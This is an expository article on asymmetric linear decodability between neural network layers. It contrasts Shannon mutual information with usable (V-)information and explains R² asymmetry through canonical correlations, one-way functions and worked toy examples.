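# One-way decodability between two models: asymmetric information for limited decoders and what counts as the same variable

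## Representations, decoders and two measures of information

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called its activations. To compare two networks, researchers often give both the same inputs, record the activations at one layer of each, and train a simple function to predict the second network's activations from the first's. They can then train another function to predict in the opposite direction. The first network's activations may predict the second's well even if the second's predict the first's badly.

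Whether this is surprising depends on the definition of "information". Under the classical definition, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, A carries exactly as much information about B as B carries about A. A newer definition counts only what a decoder of limited power can extract, and it is not symmetric in this way. Both definitions are based on the best score a decoder can get when guessing one variable from the other, but Shannon's puts no limit on the decoder's power.

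### Two models and a decoder

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines the representation of a model at a layer as a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron. If models A and B process the same inputs, corresponding rows of their tables come from the same input. When an input is picked at random, A's activations become a random vector X and B's become a random vector Y, paired because the same input produced both. How well X predicts Y therefore depends on the inputs as well as the models, and can change when the inputs change.

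A decoder is a function that takes X and returns a prediction of Y. The researcher trains it on recorded pairs of X and Y, and it is not part of either model. The most common choice is an affine function, which multiplies X by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b. Most researchers also call affine decoders "linear".

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran three language models from different families (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) on the same neutral texts and fitted an affine decoder for each of the six ordered pairs. They fitted the decoder from B to A separately instead of inverting the decoder from A to B, which has no inverse when the two models' activation vectors have different lengths. Such maps also have practical uses. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model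 Stitching*, used a trained map to transfer a probe (a small classifier that detects some property from activations) from a smaller language model to a larger one. Without retraining, the probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model.

### Entropy and mutual information

In *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, Chodrow (2019) explains entropy with a card game. A dealer will draw a card from a huge deck in which the four suits are equally common. Before the draw, the player writes down a probability for each suit. The player then receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability they gave to the suit that was drawn. The penalty is large for a confident wrong guess and close to zero for a confident right one. Up to scale and an added constant, −log p is the only penalty that depends solely on the probability given to the drawn suit and makes reporting one's true beliefs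 the best strategy.

The entropy of Y is the lowest average penalty the player can achieve, knowing the true proportions:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and four equally likely suits give 2 bits. Now let the dealer reveal the card's colour before the guess. Two suits remain possible, and the average penalty falls to 1 bit. This is the conditional entropy H(Y | X), with X the colour. The mutual information is the saving:

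I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

Play the game the other way round, guessing the colour after learning the suit. The colour alone has an entropy of 1 bit, and the suit settles it completely, so the saving is again 1 bit. This is no accident of the example, because mutual information also equals

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

and exchanging X and Y leaves this sum as it was. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, so it registers every kind of statistical dependence and not only the straight-line kind.

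Mutual information also does not depend on how either variable is written down. Renaming the suits leaves it unchanged, as long as different suits keep different names. For continuous variables, the recoding must be smooth as well as invertible. An appendix to *Adaptation of olfactory receptor abundances for efficient coding* (2018) gives the short proof. Stretching the space of X multiplies the joint density and the density of X by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio inside the logarithm.

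This property is a problem when comparing networks. Suppose the inputs are a finite set of texts and no two texts give identical activations in either model. A's activations then identify the text, which determines B's activations, and the same holds in reverse. The mutual information between the two models therefore equals the entropy of the choice of text, whatever either model has learned. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives a related result for deterministic networks whose nonlinearities are strictly increasing or decreasing. In these networks, the mutual information between the input and a layer is constant if the inputs are discrete and infinite if they are continuous. Shannon's measure can thus give the same value for two models with nearly interchangeable activations as for two models with very different ones.

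### The data processing inequality

One more property of mutual information matters here, the data processing inequality. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Computing on X cannot produce more information about Y than X already contains. In the card game, let X and Y both be the suit, so that X carries 2 bits about Y. A function that keeps only the colour reduces this to 1 bit, and no function applied to the colour can recover the lost bit.

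Let Z = t(X). X determines Z, so learning Z after X adds no information about Y, and the pair gives I(X; Y) in total. Learning Z first gives I(Z; Y), and learning X afterwards adds an amount that cannot be negative. The total is the same in either order, so I(Z; Y) cannot exceed I(X; Y). If t is invertible, Z also determines X, and the same argument with X and Z swapped shows that I(Z; Y) and I(X; Y) are equal.

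### What a limited decoder can extract

Shannon's player has unlimited skill, so it can find and use the link between X and Y without effort, however complicated the function. Real observers can't, and neither can the next layer of a network. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what several fields mean by "representation", distinguishes carrying information from holding it in a usable format. In its standard example, the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a simple linear decoder cannot extract it. Later visual areas make it linearly decodable.

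Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the same guessing game but restrict which predictors the player may use. A predictor f takes either a value x or ∅, which stands for no input, and returns a probability distribution over Y. The notation f(y | x) means the probability, or density, that f gives to y when its input is x. A decoder family V is the set of predictors that the player may use, for example all affine ones.

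The family V must satisfy one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If any predictor in V can output a distribution P, then V must also contain a predictor that always outputs P, whether it is given a value of X or the blank. The player may therefore always ignore X.

Optional ignorance guarantees that the best guess without X is still available with X, so seeing X never raises the best achievable loss. Linear predictors of the form WX, with no constant term, lack this guarantee. Suppose Y stays close to 5 and is unrelated to X, whose average is zero. Without X, the best guess is 5. With X, the best option is to set W to zero and guess 0, so seeing X would seem to have destroyed information. Adding a constant b fixes this, because setting W to zero and b to 5 makes the guess 5 again.

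The two V-entropies are the lowest average penalties that the family can reach or approach, with and without X:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f(Y | X) ]

H_V(Y | ∅) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f(Y | ∅) ]

E is the average over inputs. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The arrow replaces Shannon's semicolon because the value from X to Y can differ from the value from Y to X. The data processing inequality also does not hold in general.

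The quantity describes the best predictor in V, whether or not any system uses that predictor. A high value means that a decoder of the permitted kind could read Y from X. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that have the same one bit of usable information relative to a family, although the classifier one system runs is always right and the one the other runs is wrong half the time.

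### From log loss to R²

Usable information depends on the choice of V. If V contains only constant predictors, which ignore X, usable information is zero. Now suppose V contains every possible predictor. The average penalty of any predictor f is Shannon's conditional entropy plus the average divergence between f's distribution and the true one. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero when f outputs the true conditional distribution. Since V includes that predictor, V-entropy equals Shannon entropy and usable information equals mutual information.

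Between these ends lies the case that most comparisons of networks use. Let every predictor output a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) of one fixed width, and let X move only its centre, to WX + b. With the variance fixed at ½ in each direction, the penalty −log f(y | x) equals the squared distance between y and the predicted centre, plus a constant that cancels in the subtraction. Without X, the best centre is the mean of Y, and the average penalty is Y's total variance, the sum of the variances of all its coordinates. With X, it is the mean squared error of the best linear regression. So usable information here is total variance minus leftover error. Dividing by total variance gives

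R² = 1 − (smallest mean squared error) / (total variance of Y)

which is the share of the target's total variance that the best allowed predictor explains. Xu and colleagues state the result as I_V(X → Y) = R² × total variance. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, take the same steps for two representations of one input and arrive at R² as a directed similarity score.

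A toy case with four equally likely inputs shows the arithmetic. Model A has one unit and model B has two.

| Input | A's unit | B's first unit | B's second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Every column averages zero. B's first unit has variance 4 and its second has variance 1, for a total of 5. Doubling A's unit predicts B's first unit perfectly. A's unit is uncorrelated with B's second unit, so the best prediction of that unit is zero, with a mean squared error of 1. R² from A to B is therefore 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and the usable information is 0.8 × 5 = 4.

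Multiplying B's second unit by 4 raises its variance to 16 and the total variance to 20. The leftover error becomes 16, so R² drops to 0.2. A still predicts the first unit perfectly and the second not at all, and the mutual information between the models stays at 1 bit. R² changes because it weights each coordinate by its variance.

By contrast, recoding the source with any invertible linear map, such as one that stretches or rotates A's activations, does not change R², because the decoder can adjust W to compensate. Researchers disagree about whether a comparison should ignore such changes. Klabunde and colleagues report one argument that it should, because a following linear layer could undo any of them without altering the network's behaviour, and the reply that training is still sensitive to them.

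The true R² is unknown for real models, so researchers fit the decoder on some inputs and compute the score on others. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their decoders on 12,800 texts, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. On held-out neutral text, LLaMA's activations explained 0.70 of the variance in Gemma's, and Gemma's explained 0.48 of the variance in LLaMA's. The score was 0.69 from Qwen to Gemma and 0.53 from Gemma to Qwen. The gap between LLaMA and Qwen was small, with 0.56 from LLaMA to Qwen and 0.50 from Qwen to LLaMA. The same decoders scored only between 0.13 and 0.47 on customer reviews and answers to trivia-style questions.

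In the idealized case, a linear decoder recovers nearly all of B's activations from A's, but no linear decoder recovers much of A's from B's. The actual scores on neutral text are less clear-cut, and none is close to 0 or 1. Do two models hold the same variable if linear decoding works well in only one direction?

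## Why information for a limited decoder has a direction

A limited decoder may predict model B from model A better than A from B because the reverse prediction needs more computation than the decoder can do. Cryptography offers the most extreme examples of this. The difference may also come from the scoring rule, which can give the same error more weight in one target than in the other. Linear regression is a simple example.

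### One-way functions

A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. A function that is easy to compute but hard to invert is called one-way. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. A function h of n-bit strings is one-way if some polynomial-time algorithm computes h(x), but every polynomial-time algorithm given h(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Negligible means that, for every constant c, the chance drops below 1/n^c once n is large enough.

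The clearest example is a one-way permutation h, a one-way function that maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings and never gives two inputs the same output. Suppose model A's activations are a random n-bit string X and model B's are h(X). Each determines the other, so their mutual information is n bits.

Now let V contain only polynomial-time predictors. The decoder can compute h(X) from X by running h, so the average penalty falls from n bits to zero and the usable information is n bits. To recover X from h(X), the decoder would have to invert h. Xu and colleagues use this argument to show that usable information can be much larger in one direction than in the other.

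Finzi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the penalty in the hard direction. Given h(X), a predictor assigns a probability to each candidate for X. If the correct candidate gets probability φ, the penalty is −log φ. A single sample from the predictor's distribution inverts h with probability φ. Because h is one-way, the average of φ must eventually fall below 1/n^c for every constant c. By Jensen's inequality, the average of −log φ is at least −log of the average φ, so the average penalty eventually exceeds c log n for every c.

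The proof works only if predictors can generate samples. If V required predictors only to assign a probability to any candidate they receive, a predictor could compute h of the candidate and assign probability 1 if the result matched the value it was given and 0 otherwise. It would score perfectly without inverting h, and the difference between the two directions would vanish. Finzi and colleagues rule this out by requiring every predictor both to evaluate probabilities and to sample from its distribution.

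In Shannon's theory, the total prediction loss is the same whether one predicts X and then Y or Y and then X. Their theorem implies that for polynomial-time predictors and a one-way permutation, the second order has a higher loss, by a margin that grows with n. A polynomial-time model that can predict in both orders and does nearly perfectly in the easy one must therefore violate Bayes' theorem, giving some pairs a different joint probability in each order.

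### How much the output still reveals

Even if h is one-way, h(X) can contain usable information about X. For example, h could apply a one-way permutation g to the first half of X and copy the second half unchanged. This function is one-way because inverting it requires inverting g, but a decoder can read the second half of X directly from the output.

Even when h hides X as well as possible, a decoder can gain a little information about X by guessing and checking. It draws k random candidates, runs h on each, and outputs a match if it finds one. This makes it about k times as likely to find X as with a single guess, which saves about log₂ k bits. A million candidates save about 20 bits, or 2% of a 1,000-bit string. Usable information in the hard direction can therefore be a tiny share of n, but only under the stronger assumption that no efficient method does much better than guessing and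 checking.

Ordinary one-wayness is enough to bring the usable information about a single well-chosen bit close to zero. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) describes a case where we pick a random set of positions in X and ask whether the number of 1s at those positions is odd or even. Anyone who has X can count them. For someone who has only h(X) and the list of positions, a theorem of Goldreich and Levin shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat a coin flip by more than a negligible margin. The Shannon information about the answer is 1 bit in both cases.

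Finzi and colleagues also looked for this kind of asymmetry in trained networks. They used rule 30, a simple program that updates a row of black and white cells, with each cell's next colour set by its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Researchers believe that rule 30 is hard to run backwards, though it is not one of the functions that cryptographers use. The team trained a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) to predict, from the starting row, the row eight steps later, and also to predict the starting row from that later row. Its loss reached the Shannon limit in the forward direction but stayed above it in the backward direction.

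They found a milder asymmetry in chess. One set of training texts gave each game's moves and then the final board, and another gave the board first. The moves determine the board, so in Shannon's theory both orders take the same total number of bits. But the networks had a higher loss when the board came first, because they then had to infer how the game had reached that position. With little training compute the difference disappeared, probably because the networks had learned only surface statistics that both orders share. Chess has no proven gap between an easy and a hard direction, so this result depends on the networks and compute they used.

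### What the argument assumes about cryptography

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but it is very commonly assumed that they do. Liu and Pass (2020) explain in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if secure private-key encryption does, and that the same holds for digital signatures and pseudorandom generators. If one-way functions don't exist, all of these can be broken in principle.

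Liu and Pass prove another equivalence, which involves the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. One-way functions exist exactly when every efficient algorithm gets this length wrong for a noticeable fraction of strings.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it, with no time limit. Like Shannon information, it is symmetric, in that x contains as much information about y as y does about x, up to a small error. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) reports that Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023) studied a version with a time limit and random coin tosses. They showed that the symmetry fails on average exactly when one-way functions exist, so in that setting information has a direction if and only if basic cryptography is possible.

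Polynomial time allows much more computation than one layer of a network can do. Finzi and colleagues note that cryptographers have also built functions similar to one-way functions for tighter limits, such as quadratic time or shallow circuits, and suggest that such limits may matter more in machine learning. Most comparisons of networks use affine decoders, which are weaker still. The asymmetry for affine decoders doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, because an affine map cannot multiply two of its inputs. But these decoders are usually scored by R², which is itself asymmetric.

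### Where the direction of R² comes from

Let X and Y be two representations, with each unit centered to mean zero. Canonical correlation analysis, which Hotelling introduced in 1936, finds matching directions in the two. The first pair consists of the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly with each other. These sums, scaled to variance 1, are u₁ and v₁, and their correlation is ρ₁. The next pair, u₂ and v₂, has the strongest correlation possible while being uncorrelated with the first pair. The process continues until there are as many pairs as the smaller representation has dimensions.

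The resulting ρᵢ are the canonical correlations. The procedure treats X and Y alike, so swapping them leaves the correlations unchanged. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on the method, contrasts this with regression, where it matters which variable is the input and which is the output.

If Y has more dimensions than X, some of Y is left over. Cover the rest with further sums v, each of variance 1 and uncorrelated with the others. X has no linear relation to these, so their ρᵢ is zero. Y can now be written as

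Y = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

where each wᵢ is a fixed vector that turns the number vᵢ back into activations. Because the v's are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the total variance of Y is the sum of the squared lengths |wᵢ|². The share that belongs to vᵢ is

sᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ |wⱼ|²

The best linear prediction of vᵢ from X is ρᵢuᵢ, which leaves an error with variance 1 − ρᵢ². Errors for different i are uncorrelated, so the smallest mean squared error for the whole of Y is Σ (1 − ρᵢ²)|wᵢ|². Dividing by the total variance and subtracting from 1 gives

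R²(X → Y) = Σ sᵢ ρᵢ²

In the other direction the same steps give

R²(Y → X) = Σ tᵢ ρᵢ²

where tᵢ is the share of X's variance that belongs to uᵢ. The correlations are the same in both formulas. Only the weights differ.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, derive this weighted average for targets that have no more units than the source. Stewart and Love proposed a closely related measure, the redundancy index, in 1968. As Brainder's *Redundancy in canonical correlation analysis* (2019) explains, the index multiplies each squared canonical correlation by the share of variance its direction extracts from one set of variables. It uses correlations with the original variables, so every variable counts equally whatever its scale, but it is still not symmetric. Cramer and Nicewander (1979), in *Some Symmetric, Invariant Measures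 of Multivariate Association*, therefore separate redundancy from measures of association that depend only on the canonical correlations.

The weights can make R² very different in the two directions. Let x, y and z be independent bits, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Model A has two units, 10x and y, and model B has two units, x and 10z. The models share only x, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. B predicts A's first unit perfectly, and that unit has 100/101 of A's variance, so R² from B to A is 0.99. A also predicts B's first unit perfectly, but that unit has only 1/101 of B's variance, so R² from A to B is 0.01. These scores look like nearly perfect one-way decodability, even though a linear decoder can read the shared bit without error in either direction.

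For the language models in the previous section, R² was 0.70 from LLaMA to Gemma and 0.48 from Gemma to LLaMA. If the decoders were the best possible linear ones, both numbers would be differently weighted averages of the same squared correlations. The gap would then mean that more of Gemma's variance than of LLaMA's lies along directions that the two models share. How well those directions match could not explain the gap, because the match is symmetric. Real decoders are only approximately optimal, because researchers fit them to limited data and penalize large weights, so some of the gap may have other causes.

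If a linear map predicts A from B perfectly (R² = 1), then B contains a linearly recoded copy of A. The R² for predicting B from A is the share of B's variance that belongs to this copy. If B has no further dimensions, the copy is all of B, and this R² is also 1. Perfect linear prediction in only one direction therefore requires the source to vary along more independent directions than the target.

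These formulas describe the true correlations, which small samples can exaggerate. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any similarity score that is unchanged by invertible linear recodings of the source will be the same for every source with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. For R² measured on the inputs used for fitting, that score is 1. Without held-out data, a researcher could find perfect prediction in both directions between unrelated models.

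### Linear scores with no direction

If X and Y are single numbers, there is only one canonical correlation, ρ, and it has all the weight in both formulas, so R² equals ρ² in both directions. Asymmetry requires at least two dimensions in one of the models. It also requires unequal canonical correlations, counting the zeros for leftover directions, because a weighted average of equal numbers does not depend on the weights.

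Even in many dimensions, a different scoring rule can remove the direction without changing the predictions. The family behind R² allows only bell curves of one fixed width. If the decoder also fits the covariance matrix of the noise, the curve can be narrow in dimensions where predictions are good and wide in dimensions where they are poor. This matrix is the same for all values of X, and the decoder fits a separate one for guessing without X.

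Measure Y along v₁, v₂ and so on. Before the decoder sees X, each of these has variance 1. Afterwards, the remaining error has variance 1 − ρᵢ². The average penalty of the best-fitting bell curve is half the logarithm of the variance plus a constant, so each direction saves −½ log(1 − ρᵢ²). Converting back to Y's original units adds the same amount to the penalty with and without X, which cancels. The usable information is therefore

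I_V(X → Y) = −½ Σ log(1 − ρᵢ²)

This formula depends only on the canonical correlations, so its value is the same from Y to X as from X to Y. It is called the log-determinant score because it equals half the difference between the log determinants of Y's covariance matrix and the error covariance matrix.

The best centre is still the ordinary linear regression, as for R², so restricting the decoder to linear maps does not by itself give the score a direction. R² weights each error by its squared size, so directions with large variance dominate. The log-determinant score measures each error relative to the variance of its own direction, so scale has no effect. In the example with 10x and 10z, suppose B has only a noisy copy of x, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the original. R² is then 0.80 from B to A and 0.008 from A to B, while the log-determinant score is 1.2 bits both ways.

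Usable information still depends on direction if the decoder is allowed to fit one overall noise width but not the full covariance matrix. It then becomes −(d/2) log(1 − R²), where d is the number of units in Y, and both d and R² can differ between the two directions.

When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the log-determinant score equals Shannon's mutual information, and *Database Alignment with Gaussian Features* (2019) gives the same formula. In this case, no decoder can do better than a linear one with fitted noise. *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) adds that, for Gaussian data, the leading canonical directions are the low-dimensional summaries that keep the most mutual information.

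A single perfect correlation makes the score infinite, which is a practical weakness. An infinite score is correct for Gaussian variables, since two identical ones have infinite mutual information, as *A New Approach to Lossy Network Compression* (2019) notes. It is wrong for bits, because a shared bit carries only 1 bit of information. *Self-Supervised Learning with an Information Maximization Criterion* (2022) keeps the score finite by adding a small constant ε to the variances. The score is still symmetric, but its value now depends on the researcher's choice of ε.

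### Two bits and their product

In the worked examples of linear decoding so far, B had a unit that A contained no information about. In the next one, as with the one-way permutation, A determines every part of B, and only the decoder's limits prevent it from recovering B from A.

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent bits, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Model A has the units x₁ and x₂. Model B has the same two units and a third, c·x₁x₂, where the constant c sets its scale.

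| x₁ | x₂ | A's units | B's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, c |
| 1 | −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1, −c |
| −1 | 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1, −c |
| −1 | −1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1, c |

To predict A from B, a linear decoder copies the first two units and ignores the third, so R² is 1.

From A to B, the decoder again copies the first two units. The third is uncorrelated with both x₁ and x₂. If x₁ is 1, for example, the product is as likely to be positive as negative, and the same is true if x₁ is −1. The best linear prediction of the third unit is therefore always zero, which leaves an error of c². B's total variance is 2 + c², so

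R²(A → B) = 2 / (2 + c²)

| c | R² from B to A | R² from A to B | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.995 | 2 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 1 | 0.182 | 2 bits |

Mutual information stays at 2 bits because each model has a different activation pattern for each of the four inputs. In every row of the table, a linear decoder recovers x₁ and x₂ perfectly from A but none of the product. R² drops from 0.995 to 0.182 only because the product accounts for more of B's variance. With c = 0.1, a researcher who looked only at R² could easily miss that a linear decoder can't recover one of B's three units from A at all.

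Scaling every unit to variance 1 is a common precaution. Here it amounts to setting c to 1, which gives 0.667 from A to B. Scaling removes the effect of c but leaves the asymmetry.

A symmetric score does not show the problem. The canonical correlations between A and B are 1 and 1, with a 0 for B's leftover direction. Kornblith and colleagues discuss a summary that averages the squared canonical correlations over the dimensions of the smaller representation. Here it equals 1, the same as for two identical models. The log-determinant score is infinite. With ε = 0.01 it is about 5.7 bits in both directions, whatever c is, still well above the true 2 bits. Both scores measure how well the shared directions match and leave out the direction that A's linear decoder misses.

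Usable information before the division by total variance is symmetric here too. With fixed-width noise it is R² times the target's variance, which is 2 in both directions for every c. The scores differ because this value is then divided by the target's variance, which is 2 for A and 2 + c² for B. Undivided usable information is not always symmetric, however. With the units 10x, y for A and x, 10z for B, it was 100 from B to A and 1 from A to B.

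Shannon's mutual information is symmetric, but dividing it by the target's entropy can make it depend on direction. In the card game, this ratio is 1/2 for predicting suit from colour, because the colour supplies 1 of the suit's 2 bits, and 1 for predicting colour from suit. In the example with two bits and their product, the ratio is 1 in both directions because each model determines the other completely. The asymmetry of R² in that example therefore requires both the division and a decoder that cannot multiply.

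The asymmetry disappears if we extend V slightly to let the decoder also use products of A's units. The decoder can then compute x₁x₂, multiply it by c, and reproduce B's third unit exactly, so R² is 1 in both directions for every value of c.

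## How computation makes information readable to another model

A linear decoder cannot compute a product, even from a source that contains both factors. Either the decoder must be allowed to multiply, or the source model can multiply the factors before the decoder reads its activations. Multiplying in the source model cannot raise the mutual information between the two models, by Shannon's data processing inequality, but it can raise usable information, sometimes from zero to the maximum.

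### The decryption example

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, an encryption system in which anyone can have the public key, which encrypts messages, but only the recipient has the key that decrypts them. Let X be an encrypted message, t(X) its plain text, and Y a label such as the message's topic. In the basic form of RSA, X and t(X) determine each other. Anyone can encrypt the plain text with the public key, and an observer with unlimited time could factor the large number in that key and recover the plain text from X. X and t(X) therefore have the same mutual information with Y.

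Now let V contain programs that process ordinary language. They can guess the topic from the plain text but get almost nothing from the encrypted text, so

I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Xu and colleagues make the same point about image recognition. Features computed from an image can't have more mutual information with its label than the raw pixels have, but simple classifiers can predict the label much better from good features than from pixels.

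### When processing cannot help

In this example, V contains programs that read plain text, but none that decrypt a message before reading it. If V contained those too, decrypting the message in advance would not help.

To state this in general, write f∘t for the predictor that applies t to its input and then applies f to the result. Given the blank ∅, it makes the same guess as f. Suppose that for every f in V, the predictor f∘t is also in V. Then

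I_V(t(X) → Y) ≤ I_V(X → Y)

The proof is short. When f predicts Y from t(X), its average penalty is the same as that of f∘t predicting Y from X. Since f∘t is in V, the best predictor in V must do at least as well from X:

H_V(Y | t(X)) = inf over f in V of E[ −log (f∘t)(Y | X) ] ≥ inf over g in V of E[ −log g(Y | X) ] = H_V(Y | X)

The penalty without input, H_V(Y | ∅), is the same for X and t(X). Subtracting both sides from it gives the result. If t changes the number of units, X and t(X) need separate decoder families. The proof still works if applying t before any decoder for t(X) gives a decoder in the family for X, and if both families allow the same guesses without input.

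The argument does not depend on the logarithmic penalty. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, proves a version for decisions in general, where the processing may also add noise. The inequality holds for any restricted set of decision rules that stay permitted when the processing step comes first. For example, a requirement to treat two groups equally meets this condition automatically because it depends only on the resulting decisions, and f∘t applied to X makes the same decisions as f applied to t(X). Limits on computation do not automatically meet the condition because f∘t may need more computation than f. Van Rooyen leaves these limits to future work.

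For usable information, whether the condition holds depends on both V and t:

- If V contains every predictor, it holds for every t, and the result is Shannon's inequality.
- If V contains all polynomial-time predictors, it holds for every polynomial-time t, because running one such computation after another still takes polynomial time. Meyer, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Computational relative entropy*, have a parallel result in quantum information theory. Their measure of how well an observer with polynomial resources can tell two quantum states apart does not increase under polynomial processing.
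- If V contains all affine predictors, it holds for every affine t. With t(x) = Mx + c and a decoder that predicts Wx + b, the combination predicts WMx + (Wc + b), which is again affine.

Linear steps therefore never help a linear decoder. Most network layers also contain a nonlinear function, and putting such a layer in front of a linear decoder generally gives a predictor outside V. The theorem then does not apply, and usable information can rise.

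The theorem describes the best decoder in V, and a decoder trained on limited data may be worse. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied a classifier that estimates the means of two round Gaussian classes in 2,000 dimensions and assigns each new point to the class with the nearer mean. A linear map reduced the data to 1,000 dimensions without shrinking the distance between the true means, so the dimensions it removed contained only noise. With 10,000 training examples, split evenly between the classes, this gave a relative reduction in the error rate of about 5% or 6%, depending on how well separated the classes were. The benefit disappears as the training set grows without limit. A linear layer can therefore raise the measured score, although it cannot raise the true usable information.

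### A step in the source model

Let x₁ and x₂ again be independent bits, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Model A's first layer has the units x₁ and x₂, and model B has a unit x₁x₂. The product is uncorrelated with both bits, so R² from A's first layer to B's unit is 0.

Now add a second layer to A. It uses the ReLU function, a common nonlinearity that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layer has two units:

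h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are identical. A linear decoder can obtain the product by adding the two units and subtracting 1, so R² rises from 0 to 1.

The second layer has less Shannon information about the input than the first because it gives the same activations in the two middle rows. Its entropy is 1.5 bits instead of 2. The computation that made the product readable also made the individual bits harder to read. The best prediction of x₁ from the second layer is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which has an R² of 0.5, whereas the first layer gives x₁ exactly.

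### A step in the target model

Computation in the target model can also change the score. Let X, a standard normal variable, be A's only unit, and let B's layer contain X³. The average of X⁴ is 3 and the average of X⁶ is 15, so the covariance of X and X³ is 3 and the variance of X³ is 15. The best linear prediction is 3X, and

R² = 3² / (1 × 15) = 0.6

If B's next layer takes the cube root, its unit is X and R² becomes 1. A hasn't changed, and the mutual information is the same because the cube root is invertible.

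The condition in the proof concerns steps applied to the source X. Whether a step applied to the target Y changes usable information depends on which distributions the decoder may output. An invertible step s turns any predicted distribution for Y into one for s(Y). If s maps the decoder family for Y exactly onto the family for s(Y), usable information stays the same, because changing variables adds the same amount to the penalty with and without X.

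The cube root fails this test because it does not turn bell curves into bell curves. R² corresponds to bell curves of fixed width, so even stretching the target fails, because it changes the width. Linear steps in the target model can therefore raise R², although linear steps in the source model cannot. For example, if B's next layer drops a unit that cannot be predicted at all from A, R² rises because that unit's variance no longer counts toward the total.

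The result also depends on the choice of score. With fixed-width curves, usable information is R² times the target's variance. Taking the cube root raises R² from 0.6 to 1 but lowers this usable information from 0.6 × 15 = 9 to 1 × 1 = 1. If the decoder also fits the noise width, usable information instead rises from about 0.66 bits to infinity.

### Which layers to compare

A comparison of two models depends on the layers chosen, because each layer can change what a linear decoder can read. Suppose A has the two layers described above, with x₁ and x₂ in the first and h₁ and h₂ in the second. B's first layer also contains x₁ and x₂, but its second layer contains only x₁x₂.

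| A's layer | B's layer | R² from A to B | R² from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 1 | 1 |
| First | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Second | First | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Second | Second | 1 | 0.33 |

The first layers of A and B predict each other perfectly. The second layers show strong one-way decodability, and A's first layer and B's second layer seem unrelated. A researcher who compared only one pair of layers could reach any of these conclusions about the two models. Which layer of A is the better source depends on which layer of B the decoder has to predict.

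The table also shows that the input need not be the best predictor of another model's layer. The input, the pair x₁ and x₂, determines every layer of both models, so no layer of A can have more mutual information with B's second layer than the input has. But a linear decoder predicts B's second layer perfectly from A's second layer and not at all from the input.

A failed linear prediction therefore does not show that the information is absent. A's first layer completely determines B's second layer, but the R² between them is 0. A successful prediction on new data is stronger evidence, at least that the source and target are related. If the best linear decoder has an R² above zero, the two must be correlated, so they cannot be independent.

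### Has the computation created information?

Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information. A natural objection is that A's second layer has created nothing and has only done work that the decoder would otherwise have had to do. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) take a similar view in *Data Checklist*, which uses V-information to test datasets for flaws. They agree that a feature computed from the input can have more usable information than the input, but they say this does not violate the data processing inequality, because the feature only makes existing information easier to use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses the same kind of measure, calls the gain from decryption a violation of the inequality.

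This disagreement is mostly about what "information" means. Shannon's theorem is about mutual information, which decryption does not increase. The corresponding inequality for usable information is false unless V and t meet the condition above.

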